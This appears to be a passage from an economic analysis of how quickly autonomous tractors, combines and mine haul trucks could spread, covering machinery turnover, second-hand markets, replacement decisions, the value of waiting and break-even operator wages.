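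None of these machines had a replacement rate of 4 per cent. At 2.3 per cent a year, new tractors would take more than 21 years to make up half the stock, compared with 12.5 years at the trade's figure of 4 per cent. Forecasts of the spread of autonomous tractors that use the 4 per cent rate will therefore be much too early, even if every new tractor is autonomous.

The claim does match the rate at which combines leave farms. American farms had 323,347 combines in 2017, and manufacturers added 39,455 over the next five years, yet only 298,301 remained in 2022. About 64,500 had gone, or 4 per cent of the original stock a year. Some were scrapped, some probably went abroad, and others may have stood on land that no longer counted as a farm. Farmers seem to need fewer combines, perhaps because one large new machine can do the work of several old ones. The estimated service life of a combine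 is 38 years based on the number of new machines added, or 25 based on the number that left. For tractors, the estimates are 43 and 29 years.

The census may also overstate the age of the machinery in use. Dennis Kellogg, who farms in Michigan, told Michigan Public that he would never again use some of the old machinery around his farm, though he takes parts from it. If other farmers count such machines in the census, working machines are replaced faster than the table suggests. The trade's figure might also hold if machinery is measured by value, since one new tractor is worth many old ones.

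Sales figures support the claim less well than they first seem to, because many small tractors evidently go to people who do not farm. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers' *United States Ag Tractor and Combine Report* (2026) records sales of 195,857 tractors in 2025, or 5.2 per cent of the census stock, but 122,854 of them had less than 40 horsepower. The census found only 104,925 farm tractors of that size built in the five years 2018–2022.

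Larger tractors make a fairer comparison. Manufacturers sold 27,166 tractors of 100 horsepower or more in 2024 (2.2 per cent of the census stock) and 20,191 in 2025 (1.6 per cent), counting all four-wheel-drive models. Combine sales fell from 5,556 (1.9 per cent) to 3,579 (1.2 per cent). The census measures horsepower at the shaft that drives the implements and the association may measure it differently, but that difference could not explain a gap of this size.

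Farm machinery sales swing too much for the assumption of constant sales to fit well. Among tractors of 100 horsepower or more, the share built in the previous five years was 12.4 per cent in 2007 and 16.1 per cent in 2012, according to Kanicki. It was 14.5 per cent in the 2017 census and 12.2 per cent in the 2022 census. New sales have fallen further since, with 105,185 tractors of all sizes sold in the first seven months of 2026, down 13.1 per cent on the year before, according to Farm Policy News' *Tractor Sales Fall in July Amid Continued Ag Economy Pressure* (2026). In February, executives at the manufacturer Deere told investors that the fleet was still getting older and that they expected 2026 to be the bottom of the current cycle, according to the company's *DE 1Q26 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

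Farmers keep old tractors partly because new ones change less than they used to. Drew Kientzy, an agricultural analyst at the University of Missouri, told Michigan Public that technical advances once made older equipment obsolete, but that much farm equipment took on roughly its present form in the mid-1990s. Since then, farmers have been able to get by with older models and add new technology to them.

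### Road trucks and mine haul trucks

The evidence on trucks is thinner. Like tractors, long-distance trucks leave their first owner well before the end of their service life. Large carriers usually sell them after a few years, while their resale value is still good, and smaller firms then run them for many more. Sandhills Global's *Used Truck Fleets Continue to Age Amidst Ongoing Inventory Decline*, from a company that runs online marketplaces for used machinery, reports that some organisations have put off renewing their fleets and that the used trucks on offer are getting older.

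A mine haul truck works so many hours that its service life is easier to state in hours than in years. If one lasts 60,000 hours, it wears out after 12 years at 5,000 hours a year, and in less than nine at 7,000. By the turnover formula, a mine running its trucks 5,000 hours a year and buying only autonomous replacements would have half its fleet autonomous after six years. If autonomous trucks run more hours a year than the ones they replace, they also wear out sooner, which speeds up turnover further. On these assumptions, a mine would reach the halfway point in less than a third of the roughly 21 years a region of farms would need.

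### The second-hand market

Most farms rarely buy new machines. According to USDA, 1.5 million farms had a tractor in 2022, but only a fifth of them had one built in the previous five years. About one in seven farms with a combine had one that new. The rest bought used machines or kept what they had.

These farms get new technology late. The cattle farm in the invented example got its tractor when it was 13 years old. If every tractor built from year 0 onwards were autonomous, that farm would get its first one in year 13, even if it wanted autonomy and replaced its old tractor on schedule. In the example, farms like this one have about half of the tractors but do only a seventh of the work.

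The used-machine market lets first owners replace their machines often, because selling the old machine pays for part of the new one. Some do so every year. In early 2026, AgWeb's *Machinery Pete* quoted the podcast host Casey Seymour as saying that fewer than 900 one-year-old combines were for sale, which he considered a shortage. But replacing a machine has become more expensive. AgWeb's *The High-Stakes Math of Machinery Management* puts the loss on a typical trade-in at $150,000 to $250,000, up from $75,000 to $100,000. Machines lose about the same percentage of their value as before, but new ones cost more.

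When first owners wait longer to replace their machines, the supply of young used machines shrinks. Greg Peterson, who tracks auction prices as Machinery Pete, found that auctions of machines up to three years old fell by more than half in 2025. Part of the drop reflects an unusual 2024, when dealers auctioned large numbers of surplus machines. Some auctioneers also expect a shortage of used equipment seven to ten years old. This effect is delayed but hard to avoid, because any drop in new combine sales in 2025 reduces the supply of seven-year-old combines in 2032.

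The price evidence is mixed. farmdoc daily (2026) reports that stocks of used tractors at the end of 2025 were 15.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, yet asking prices had drifted down for eleven months. Peterson saw auction prices for machines in good condition rise in November and December. Both may be right, since asking prices cover machines in any condition and sellers who ask too much have to lower their prices. *Replacement Strategies for Farm Machinery* (2016) says a weak farm economy may make used machinery cheaper, but the rise Peterson saw in a weak year suggests that many farmers have bought used machines instead of new ones. Some old models have gained value because owners can fit them with new technology. AgWeb's *Technology and Retrofit Options Shift Dynamics In Used Market* (2026) cites a 2010 crop sprayer that sold for $93,000 in May 2026.

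A shorter ownership period does not by itself make the stock of tractors turn over faster. If grain farms traded in their tractors every three years instead of every five, dealers would have more young used tractors to sell, and used prices would fall. Dairy farms would then replace their tractors sooner and pass on younger ones. But the national stock would become more modern only when cattle farms at the end of the chain scrapped their oldest machines earlier, or when exporters took those machines out of the country.

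Resale also affects what autonomy costs the first buyer. If the dairy farm has no use for a tractor that tills alone, or would have to pay a yearly fee to keep that function working, it will pay little extra for autonomy. The grain farm then has to recover almost the whole price of autonomy in the five years it owns the tractor.

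## When an owner replaces a machine, and when it pays to wait

The turnover formula treated a machine's service life as fixed, but owners decide every year whether to keep or replace it. A tractor that one farm scraps may be worth running on another, and a farm may scrap its tractor sooner if wages rise or new tractors get cheaper. How long old machines delay autonomy therefore depends partly on how much autonomy is worth to their owners.

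### When an old machine is worth keeping

The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter set out the standard replacement rule in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). He wanted to explain why factories with the latest equipment compete in the same industry with factories whose equipment is decades old. His explanation was that buyers and owners face different costs. Someone buying a new machine has to recover its price as well as its running cost. Someone who already has a machine can't undo the purchase, so only the running cost matters, which includes fuel, repairs and the operator's pay. The owner should keep the old machine as long as its yearly running cost is below the full yearly cost of a new one:

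c_old < c_new + K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here c_old and c_new are the yearly running costs of the two machines, K is the price of the new one, r the interest rate and n the number of years the new machine will last. The last term is the yearly payment that would pay off a loan of K over n years.

Economists call the price already paid for a machine a sunk cost. *Replacement Analysis* gives the example of a machine that cost its owner $50,000 five years ago and is now worth $8,000. The $50,000 has no bearing on whether to replace the machine, but the $8,000 does, because the owner could get that much by selling it today.

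A hypothetical farm runs one tractor for 500 hours a year and pays the operator $25 an hour. The tractor still works but has no resale value. The farmer could replace it with a conventional tractor for $250,000 or an autonomous one for $300,000, and would keep either for 20 years.

| Yearly cost | Keep the old tractor | Buy a conventional tractor | Buy an autonomous tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or remote supervisor | $12,500 | $12,500 | $2,500 |
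| Fuel and repairs | $20,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Price, spread over 20 years at 5% interest | $0 | $20,100 | $24,100 |
| Total | $32,500 | $44,600 | $38,600 |

The autonomous tractor is the best one to buy, and a farmer whose tractor has just died should buy it. A farmer whose old tractor still works should keep it. The autonomous tractor costs $18,000 a year less to run, but even with that saving, replacing the old tractor would cost $6,100 a year more than keeping it. If the old tractor's repair bill rises by $1,500 each year, keeping it remains cheaper for five seasons.

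How long the farmer waits to replace the old tractor depends on the price of autonomy as well as on wear, the usual explanation. If the autonomous tractor cost $220,000, its full yearly cost would be about $32,200, and the farmer would save money by scrapping a working tractor at once. Higher wages would also shorten the wait, because the operator's pay is the largest difference between the two machines' running costs. Slow replacement and poor returns are therefore partly the same cause of autonomy's slow spread.

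Resale value also changes the answer. Suppose a dealer would pay $60,000 for the old tractor today and $54,000 in a year. Keeping it for that year would cost the farmer another $9,000, with $6,000 in lost value and $3,000 in interest on the money tied up in it. That brings the total to $41,500, so the farmer should sell. This is one reason a grain farm trades in a five-year-old tractor that still runs well, while a cattle farm keeps one with almost no resale value until the gearbox fails.

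### Bus engines in Madison

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, tested whether a real manager weighs costs in this way. He studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher gave him monthly odometer readings and repair diaries for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. In that time Zurcher replaced an engine 124 times, on average after 68 months and about 216,000 miles. Each replacement cost around $8,000 and usually used an old engine that the company's own workshop had rebuilt.

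In Rust's model, Zurcher has two options every month. He can keep the engine and pay for maintenance that grows more expensive with mileage, or he can pay for a replacement and start again from zero miles. He chooses the option with the higher value:

V(x) = max { −c(x) + β E[V(x + m)], −R − c(0) + β E[V(m)] }

In this equation, x is the mileage since the last replacement and c(x) is the monthly cost at that mileage, including the passengers' goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. R is the cost of a replacement, m is the miles the bus will cover in the coming month, and E is the average over the possible values of m. β is the weight Zurcher gives next month's costs compared with this month's. V appears on both sides because the best choice today depends on the best choices later, so Rust had to solve for it by repeated calculation on a computer.

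In this version of the model, Zurcher always replaces an engine at the same mileage, but he actually replaced some at about 82,000 miles and others at 387,000. Rust therefore added a term to each option for things Zurcher knew that the records left out, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a workshop with no free bay. With these terms, replacement becomes more likely as mileage rises, but is never certain. In the version Rust preferred, the chance levels off at about 7 per cent a month. When Rust asked which of several such curves best described his practice, Zurcher picked this kind.

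Rust had no maintenance bills, so he estimated the costs that would justify Zurcher's decisions. For the newer buses, he estimated that monthly maintenance rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine cost $225 a month more to maintain than one with a fresh engine. For the buses bought in 1975, the rise was only $1.70. The difference would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines more than a year sooner, even though they cost about 25 per cent more to replace.

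He also seems to have looked ahead. A short-sighted manager, with β at zero, would replace an engine only when a single month's running costs exceeded the price of a replacement. Rust found that a forward-looking model fitted the decisions better. The evidence was strong for all the buses together but weaker for the 1975 buses alone. For those, a short-sighted manager's decisions would produce a difference in fit that large about one time in twenty. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found errors in how Rust had processed the data, but correcting them made only modest differences and left the test results essentially the same.

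Even among the 1975 buses, engines lasted anywhere from 28 to 116 months, so the single service life in the turnover formula is an average over many separate decisions. Zurcher also moved older buses to charter work and quieter routes, much as a tractor passes from a grain farm to a cattle farm, though the buses kept the same owner.

The study covers one experienced man at one company, so it can't show that owners in general decide this well. Cho and Rust (2008), in *Is econometrics useful for private policy making?*, later analysed a car-rental company's replacement policy to help managers make such decisions. Madison's engines also differ from autonomous machines, because Zurcher thought a rebuilt engine was at least as good as a new one and so had no reason to expect a much better engine next year.

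### The value of waiting

A buyer of autonomy has reason to expect better versions later. Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, argued in 1976 that expectations about future improvements strongly influence when firms buy a new technology. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested this on firms' decisions and found support.

Suppose the farmer with the old tractor plans to run it for five more seasons and could buy a retrofit kit for $40,000. The kit would save $10,000 a season by replacing an operator who costs $12,500 with a supervisor who costs $2,500. At 5 per cent interest, with each saving counted at the start of its season, the five seasons of savings are worth about $45,500 today, so the kit would pay for itself.

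That doesn't settle whether the farmer should buy it this year. A farmer who waits until next year loses one season's saving, and after that has a kit either way. Buying now costs K0, today's price. Waiting costs next year's price, K1, for which the farmer needs to set aside only K1/(1 + r) today, since the money earns interest in the meantime. Buying now is therefore better if this year's saving is at least

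K0 − K1/(1 + r).

If the price stays at $40,000, buying now is worthwhile only if the kit saves the farmer at least $1,900 a season, roughly a year's interest on the money. If the farmer expects the kit to cost $38,000 next year, the saving must reach about $3,800. At an expected price of $30,000, it must reach about $11,400. A farmer who saves $10,000 a season does better to buy now in the first two cases, but would be about $1,400 better off waiting in the third.

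The wait in the third case may be short. If the price falls by a quarter again the following year, from $30,000 to $22,500, the saving needed is only $8,600, and the farmer buys. A steady percentage fall takes fewer dollars off the price each year, so buyers who would save little wait much longer than those who would save a lot.

Expected improvements can delay a purchase just as expected price cuts can. Suppose next year's kit costs $38,000 and saves $12,000 a season instead of $10,000. Over the four remaining seasons, the extra savings are worth about $7,100 today. Buying now would therefore have to save the farmer $10,900 this year, instead of $3,800, to be worthwhile. Today's kit saves only $10,000, so the farmer waits. A manufacturer that announces a much better model for next year may therefore lose sales this year. Software updates weaken this effect if they also reach kits already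 sold.

Uncertainty is another reason to wait. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that when a purchase is hard to reverse and can be postponed, expected savings slightly above the price are not enough to justify buying. Suppose the kit will still cost $40,000 next year, but the farmer doesn't know whether it can cope with stony ground. It is equally likely to save $16,000 a season if it can and $4,000 if it can't. The average saving is still $10,000, and buying now is worth about $5,500 on average. A farmer who waits while the neighbours try the kit, and buys only if it works, gives up one season's saving but avoids a bad purchase, which makes waiting worth about $9,300 on average.

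Adkins and Paxson, in *The After-Tax Replacement Decision Under Cost and Salvage Price Uncertainty*, also found that when an ageing machine's running costs and resale value are both uncertain, an owner should replace it only once the gain exceeds the net cost by some margin. That margin would be smaller if dealers took back kits that didn't work out, and a service contract that moves the risk to the supplier could remove much of it.

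### What waiting gives up

This arithmetic leaves out what an owner learns by starting early. Chaturvedy (2026), in *Physical AI's $50 trillion opportunity requires long-term conviction*, warns executives that if they wait for a perfect solution, competitors will gain ground. He advises them to choose one problem, build experience with it and expand from there. Chaturvedy runs a venture fund that invests in industrial AI companies, so he benefits when customers buy early. Still, he thinks the full gains in heavy industry may not come for 25 years, when plants are due for renewal, and he sees the nearer opportunity in control systems, which owners replace every 5 to 15 years.

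The farmer can add the value of learning to this year's saving in the rule. If the price drops to $30,000, the saving falls short by $1,400, so learning worth more than that would justify buying now. A season's practice might be worth that much if it showed which fields suit the kit and gave the supervisor experience before the busiest weeks.

But learning is a reason to buy early only if the owner could not learn the same things by waiting. If the dealer will offer the same training next year, or a neighbour will pass on what went wrong, the early buyer has paid for knowledge that others get free. In the example of the stony ground, the farmer learns by waiting. Whether early use pays depends on how well one owner's experience helps another. A kit that works on one farm will probably work on the next one with the same soil. A mine's procedures for running driverless trucks among staff and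 other vehicles seem harder to copy.

An owner with several machines can also try the technology on one of them first. A farm with eight tractors can fit one kit now, which costs $1,400 more than waiting, and use what it learns to decide whether to spend $210,000 on kits for the other seven. Rajagopalan, Singh and Morton studied this kind of problem for firms that expect breakthroughs of unknown size at unknown dates. In their model, a firm decides how much capacity of today's technology to buy, not just whether to buy. A farm with one tractor can't split the decision this way, so large owners have a reason to adopt first even if they save no more per machine.

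Extra capacity is easier to value. A contractor who turns down work for lack of operators could use a kit to till more land. If the kit added 300 acres, each earning $20 after fuel, the first-year gain would be $16,000 instead of $10,000, and buying now would be right even with the price about to fall to $30,000. Losing ground to competitors matters less in farming than Chaturvedy's warning suggests, because a wheat grower sells at the market price regardless of what machines the neighbours use, but a haulier could lose contracts to a rival with lower costs.

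The rule can include all these gains, but the value of learning is hard to measure, so an enthusiastic manager can estimate it high enough to justify almost any purchase.

### Why sales come in waves

Machinery purchases rise and fall with farm income, although neither rule includes it. A farmer who could borrow freely and faced no risk would replace a tractor when a new one became cheaper to own, whatever that year's income. Schnitkey, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Capital Purchases and Machinery Depreciation on Illinois Grain Farms*, followed farms in an Illinois record-keeping programme. Their average net income was $446,000 in 2021 and $505,000 in 2022. Purchases of machinery and other capital peaked a year later, at $335,000 per farm in 2023. Income fell to $13,000 in 2024 and recovered only to $93,000 in 2025, while purchases fell to $236,000 and then $184,000. The economists expect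 purchases of less than $100,000 in 2026.

The lag shows that farms can spend more on capital than they earn. The average farm in 2024 spent eighteen times its net income on capital, and families covered the difference with wages from other jobs and profits from other businesses. Low incomes still reduce spending eventually. From 2015 to 2017, these farms bought less than their equipment lost in value, which Schnitkey and colleagues call "living on depreciation".

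Several things could explain the link. Farmers prefer to use their own money when they can, and lenders are more generous after good harvests. Buying in a good year also reduces taxable income when tax is highest. When crop prices are low and uncertain, a farmer may not know whether next year's acreage will justify a bigger tractor, and so has more reason to wait.

National sales fell three years in a row, and sales of the largest machines, whose buyers have the most work for autonomy to do, fell most. The 2025 figures come from AEM (2025), the American manufacturers' association, and the 2026 figures from Mashange (2026), in *Farm Machinery Demand Remains Weak as Manufacturers Manage Production*.

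| American sales | January–November 2025, change on a year earlier | January–July 2026, change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All tractors | −9.7% | −13.1% |
| Two-wheel-drive tractors, 100 horsepower or more | −23.1% | −15.5% |
| Four-wheel-drive tractors | −42.9% | −27.0% |
| Combines | −38.3% | −10.2% |

After the two falls, four-wheel-drive tractors are selling at well under half their 2024 rate. Little Apple Post's *Tractor, combine sales continue to slide* (2026) reports that tractor sales in September were still down, 16 per cent lower than a year before, and that farmers were repairing old machines or buying used ones. Dealers' service departments were busy, though some parts were hard to get. A shortage of parts raises the cost of keeping an old machine, so it puts some limit on how long farmers can postpone replacing it.

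Wear cannot explain a fall of this size, because the machines did not begin to last longer in 2024. Sales in Canada are a rough check on this, since farmers there use much the same machines. Farm Credit Canada (2025), a farm lender, reported late in 2025 that Canadian combine sales were level with the year before, while American sales were down by more than a third. Canadian sales of larger tractors did fall, though, by 10 to 20 per cent.

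Waiting for bargains does not explain the American fall either. Mashange reports that tractor prices were 1.9 per cent higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, because manufacturers had cut production and kept stocks low. A farmer who expects rising prices has a reason to buy sooner.

High interest rates weaken that reason. Southeast AgNet's *AEM Reports Sharp Decline in U.S. Tractor and Combine Sales* (2025) lists borrowing costs, along with low crop prices and thin margins, among the reasons farmers were putting off large purchases. On the invented farm, if the interest rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent, the full yearly cost of the $300,000 autonomous tractor goes from $38,600 to $45,100, and it pays to keep the old one for nine seasons instead of five. Under the waiting rule, if the tractor's price is rising by 1.9 per cent a year, the saving needed to justify buying now instead of next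 year is about $8,900 at 5 per cent interest and $16,900 at 8 per cent.

High interest rates and low farm incomes came at the same time, so their effects can't be separated in the American figures. Neither seems likely to change quickly. Farm Policy News cites a July 2026 survey in which 11 of 15 agricultural economists expected the average rate on farm operating loans to be slightly higher in 2027, and none expected it to fall. These loans pay for things like seed and fuel, but machinery loan rates tend to move in the same direction.

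Deere forecasts that sales in its division for large farm machines will grow by 5 to 15 per cent in its 2027 financial year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Deere Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026). Even if American sales of four-wheel-drive tractors rose by 15 per cent, they would still be about half their 2024 rate.

Many farms bought new machines between 2021 and 2023, when incomes were high and few manufacturers offered an autonomous tractor. Those machines are still fairly new and cheap to run. Owners on a five-year cycle would trade them in between 2026 and 2028, when autonomous models are on sale, but many will keep them longer if incomes stay low and credit stays expensive.

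## Upfront cost, hours of use and the price of the operator

An owner who is about to buy a machine, or a kit for an old one, can check whether autonomy pays by comparing one year's costs with one year's savings. The costs are the hardware, any fees to the supplier and the pay of whoever supervises the machine from a distance. The savings are the operator's pay and whatever the machine earns in extra hours, since an empty cab needs no breaks or sleep. Autonomy pays if

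w × H + v × E > K × a + f × H + s × w × H

Here H is the number of hours a year that the machine works without an operator it would otherwise need, and w is the hourly cost of that operator, including benefits. E is the number of extra hours, and v is what each of them earns after fuel, wear, fees and supervision. K is the price of the hardware, a is the share of that price charged to each year, including interest, f is the supplier's hourly fee, and s is the fraction of an hour a supervisor spends on each machine hour.

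Solving for w gives the break-even wage, the hourly cost of an operator at which autonomy and a human operator cost the same:

w* = (K × a / H + f − v × E / H) / (1 − s)

The hypothetical farmer could buy a $40,000 kit and use it for five seasons. At 5 per cent interest, the kit costs about $9,240 a year. Each machine hour takes 12 minutes of a supervisor's time. The table shows the break-even wage without extra hours, both with no fee and with an assumed fee of $10 an hour.

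| Hours a year with an empty cab | Break-even wage, no fee | Break-even wage, $10 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $58 | $70 |
| 500 | $23 | $36 |
| 1,000 | $12 | $24 |
| 5,000 | $2 | $15 |

The farmer's tractor works 500 hours and the operator costs $25 an hour, so the kit pays for itself without the fee but loses money with it. More hours of use quickly lower the break-even wage by spreading the price of the kit over more work, but the owner still pays the fee for every hour. With a $10 fee and this much supervision, the break-even wage cannot fall below $12.50, however many hours the machine works.

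Autonomy saves wages only in the hours when the cab is empty. The tractors in the invented region worked 500 hours a year but could do only 200 of them alone, which puts their owners in the top row. Such a machine therefore gives its owner a poor return. If each machine hour took half an hour of a supervisor's time, the break-even wage at 500 hours would rise from $23 to $37, and with constant supervision no wage would be high enough to break even. Extra hours lower the break-even wage, to about $8 for the contractor who could till 300 more acres and earn $6,000 from them.

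### A grain farm in Indiana

*The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines* (Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) makes this comparison for a whole farm. It models 2,610 hectares in Indiana, half in maize and half in soybeans, with two large tractors, a combine, a self-propelled sprayer and the tools that go with them. The machines would cost about $4 million new at list prices.

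Their method was a linear programme, a calculation that finds the most profitable use of limited resources when costs and returns grow in proportion to the land. It looks for the amounts X that make the total return

Σ c_j X_j

as large as possible, while for every resource i

Σ a_ij X_j ≤ b_i, with no X_j below zero.

Each X_j is the number of hectares under one plan, such as maize planted in April and harvested in October, and c_j is what a hectare of that plan earns after variable costs. Each hectare uses a_ij of a resource, such as tractor hours in April, and the farm has b_i of that resource. Hours are scarce in spring because Indiana's fields are dry enough to work for only about 13 days in April and 17 in May. A farm that runs out of hours plants some fields late and earns less from them, so a longer working day has a value in the calculation. Strine and colleagues then subtracted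 fixed costs to get the return to the owner's labour, land, management and risk.

They assumed that the same machines could run for 12 hours a day with drivers or up to 21 hours without them. They solved the model for 72,026 combinations of assumptions because nobody yet knows how well autonomous farm machines will perform or what they will cost. Hardware cost between $30,000 and $60,000 for each tractor, combine or sprayer. Fees ran from nothing to $22.24 per hectare for each pass over the field, supervision from 6 to 54 minutes per machine hour, and operators' wages from $19 to $30 an hour. The farm could hire either as many people as it wanted or nobody.

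In the case they considered likely in the short term, the hardware costs $40,000 per machine, supervision takes six minutes an hour, and the machines work 18 hours a day at 80 per cent of a human driver's efficiency. In their ideal case, the hardware costs $30,000 and the machines work 21 hours a day at full efficiency. All wages below are $30 an hour.

| Case | Hired hours a year | Fee per hectare per pass | Return per hectare, compared with the baseline |
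|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: drivers, labour available | 1,536 | none | $0 |
| Autonomous, likely case | 131 | $7.41 | −$63.41 |
| Autonomous, likely case without fees | 131 | $0 | +$4.68 |
| Autonomous, ideal case | 67 | $2.47 | −$7.70 |
| Autonomous, ideal case without fees | 67 | $0 | +$15.02 |
| Drivers, nobody to hire | 0 | none | −$1,631.20 |
| Autonomous, likely case, nobody to hire | 0 | $7.41 | −$81.60 |

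The result follows from how little labour such a farm hires. At $30 an hour, 1,536 hours cost $46,080, or less than $18 a hectare, which is the most autonomy could save on hired labour. The machines cost about $325 a hectare each year. Fees in the likely case, calculated as the difference between the return with and without them, come to about $68 a hectare. That implies a little over nine charges per hectare a year. Strine and colleagues list seven or eight passes, so the $68 may be somewhat high, but eight charges would still cost $59 a hectare.

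Autonomy saves 1,405 hired hours in the likely case, so each extra dollar on the hourly wage adds 54 cents a hectare to the saving. Closing the gap of $63.41 a hectare would take another $118 an hour, or a wage of about $148. *Are Autonomous Farm Machines Economically Ready Yet?* (Fiechter and Strine, 2026) also puts the threshold above $140, but its conclusion gives only the ideal-case threshold of $44. In Purdue Commercial AgCast's *When Will Autonomous Farm Equipment Actually Pay?* (2026), Fiechter and Strine regretted not being more direct and said that today's economics were "not in the ballpark".

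The break-even wage also depends on the fee. In the likely case, halving the fee would lower that wage from $148 an hour to about $85. At a wage of $30 an hour, the machine would break even with a fee of about 50 cents per hectare per pass, a fifteenth of what Strine and colleagues assumed. They chose the likely values after talking to farmers and people who had used the machines, and they describe some of the values as guesses. A manufacturer can cut a fee much faster than wages rise, so the $148 figure reflects one price list and is weak evidence of what autonomy must cost.

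With nobody to hire, an owner with conventional machines can work only 1,084 hectares, or 42 per cent of the farm, but still pays for the whole set of machines. Autonomy is then the better choice by about $1,550 a hectare. This is an extreme case, since few farms can hire nobody at any wage. Fiechter, who used to farm, recalled on the podcast that when he said he couldn't hire anyone, the reason may have been "how much I was willing to pay that person". In the likely case, a farm that could find an operator for $60 an hour would still do better to hire one than to buy autonomy. Strine and colleagues did not model a partial shortage, such as a farm that finds enough help except during harvest, though that is probably more common.

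Several of the model's simplifications bias it against autonomy. The set of machines is fixed, so the farm can't buy fewer or smaller ones to suit autonomy. The farm must also automate everything or nothing, even though Strine and Fiechter think tillage may be the easiest job to automate. The model repeats the same rotation for ever, with five-year average prices, yields and field days, so it has no wet springs, when a tractor that can work at night would be worth most. It also treats the owner's time as free unless there is too little of it. In the likely case without hired labour, one person could run all 2,610 hectares with a return about $213,000 a year below the baseline, and some owners might accept that for a simpler life. Strine and colleagues point to dairy farmers who bought milking robots mainly for a more flexible schedule.

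Other assumptions favour autonomy. Every case that came close to paying needed only six minutes of supervision an hour. Changes to the farm made less difference. Increasing field size from 54 to 81 hectares changed the result in the likely case by less than 20 cents a hectare. When Strine and colleagues added a second lorry to carry grain, the ideal autonomous farm did $14 a hectare better than a conventional farm with two lorries, since harvesting faster is of little use if the grain can't leave the field. The autonomous farm still earned slightly less than the baseline.

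Autonomy looks better when the farm can grow. Without a limit on land, the conventional machines can cover 3,262 hectares. In the likely case the autonomous ones cover 3,528, and the whole farm earns $107,272 more a year. In the ideal case they cover 4,699 hectares and earn $1.16 million more. These figures assume that a machine doesn't lose value faster when it is used more. If its yearly cost rises in proportion to the land it covers, the likely case earns $84,579 less than the conventional farm, and only the ideal case earns more, by $681,821. Strine and colleagues expect the true figures to fall between these two sets of estimates.

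Neither version includes the cost of land. The gain in the likely case is about $400 for each additional hectare, and Indiana cropland usually rents for more than $500 a hectare. In the ideal case the gain is about $800 a hectare if harder work adds no cost, and about $470 if it adds cost in proportion. So a farm that has to rent the additional land at the going rate would need something close to the ideal machine to cover the rent, but a farm that already owns more land than it can work would not.

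### Ten small machines or one large one

Strine and colleagues kept the farm's large machines, but autonomy may suit smaller ones better. When every machine needs a driver, a large one saves money because one person covers more land. Without drivers, that advantage shrinks. *Swarm Robots in Agriculture* (2021) compares a 272-kilowatt John Deere tractor with ten 20-kilowatt electric robots that together plough the same 1.4 hectares an hour. The tractor costs 3.2 times as much per hour to run, or about twice as much if the robots need a second set of batteries. The robot is a proposed design, so its costs are engineering estimates.

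Shockley, Dillon and Shearer (2019), in *An Economic Feasibility Assessment of Autonomous Field Machinery in Grain Crop Production*, estimated how much a farm could pay for autonomous controls before it lost money. Their highest estimate, nearly $500,000, assumes that autonomy saves on inputs and that lighter machines raise yields by compacting the soil less. With both benefits, net returns were 24 per cent higher than with conventional machinery. The break-even price varied greatly with farm size, grain prices and how much risk of bad weather the farmer would accept. Strine and colleagues cite Herron's Ohio State University thesis, *Economics of Small vs Large Scale Production Platforms in Row Crop Agriculture* (2025), as finding small autonomous machines cheaper than large ones for growing grain.

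The disagreement comes mostly from what each study counts. Strine and colleagues count a fee on every pass and assume no gain in yield. According to them, earlier findings that small robots reduce machinery investment hold only if the farmer buys the robots outright. If the farm paid a fee per hectare instead, a pass would cost the same with a small machine as with a large one.

Sensors and computers cost about the same for a small tractor as for a large one, so equipping ten small robots costs about ten times as much as equipping one large tractor. At six minutes of supervision per machine hour, ten robots also take up an hour of somebody's time for every hour they work, as much as one tractor with a driver. The fleet would therefore save no labour and would have to pay for itself through cheaper machinery, better yields or longer working hours. It may well do so on small, awkwardly shaped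 fields, where a wide machine wastes time turning, but is less likely to on the 54-hectare rectangular fields of Indiana.

Mines face the same choice of size. *Simulating the Economics of Autonomous Haulage for Mining Trucks* (Malykhanov and Vosloo, 2024) used 924 simulation runs of a model open-pit mine to compare fleets of 100-ton and 40-ton trucks. It estimated the mine's net present value, which is its expected future profit with later years discounted. Compared with 100-ton trucks with drivers, 40-ton trucks with drivers lowered the mine's value by 9 per cent, because they needed more drivers and delayed each other. Autonomous 40-ton trucks raised it by 31 per cent, and autonomous 100-ton trucks by 23 per cent. Pronto, which sells autonomous haulage systems, requested the study.

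### A haul truck that runs day and night

Autonomy pays for itself more easily in a mine than on a farm because mine trucks work so many hours. Suppose a system costs a mining company $1 million per truck, including a share of the radio network and the control room, and lasts eight years, with one person supervising ten trucks. At 5 per cent interest, it costs about $155,000 a year. If the truck runs 5,750 hours a year, the system breaks even when an operator costs about $30 an hour. That is not far above the $23 for the farm kit at 500 hours, although the mine's system costs 25 times as much. An operator who works rotating shifts at a remote site probably costs the company a good deal more than $30 an hour.

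The truck should also run longer without an operator, since it doesn't stop for meals or shift changes. Published figures come largely from Skillings, a mining trade publisher, which cites company case material in which autonomous trucks ran about 700 more hours a year and cut haulage costs by about 15 per cent. Two of its writers, Langford and Pitts, give benchmarks for 2026:

| Measure | With operators | Autonomous | Source |
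|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a year | 5,500–6,000 | 7,000 or more | Langford |
| Hours a day | 17.5–18.5 | 21–22.5 | Pitts |
| Haulage cost per tonne | $1.15 | $0.86–$0.98 | Pitts |
| Haulage cost per tonne-kilometre | $1.45–$1.85 | $0.85–$1.10 | Langford |

Langford and Pitts both put the gain in hours at around 20 per cent, but their costs differ widely. Over a three-kilometre haul, Langford's figure would come to more than $4 a tonne, almost four times Pitts's. Pitts's numbers also rest partly on data from manufacturers that sell autonomous trucks. The direction of the estimates is believable, but their levels are not reliable enough for a mine to budget on. Better evidence may come from the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. According to Skillings, a peer-reviewed study there found that autonomy raised the maximum number of daily trips per truck by 35 per cent and made loading and unloading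 about 10 per cent more efficient. The maximum is a weaker guide to an ordinary day than the average would be.

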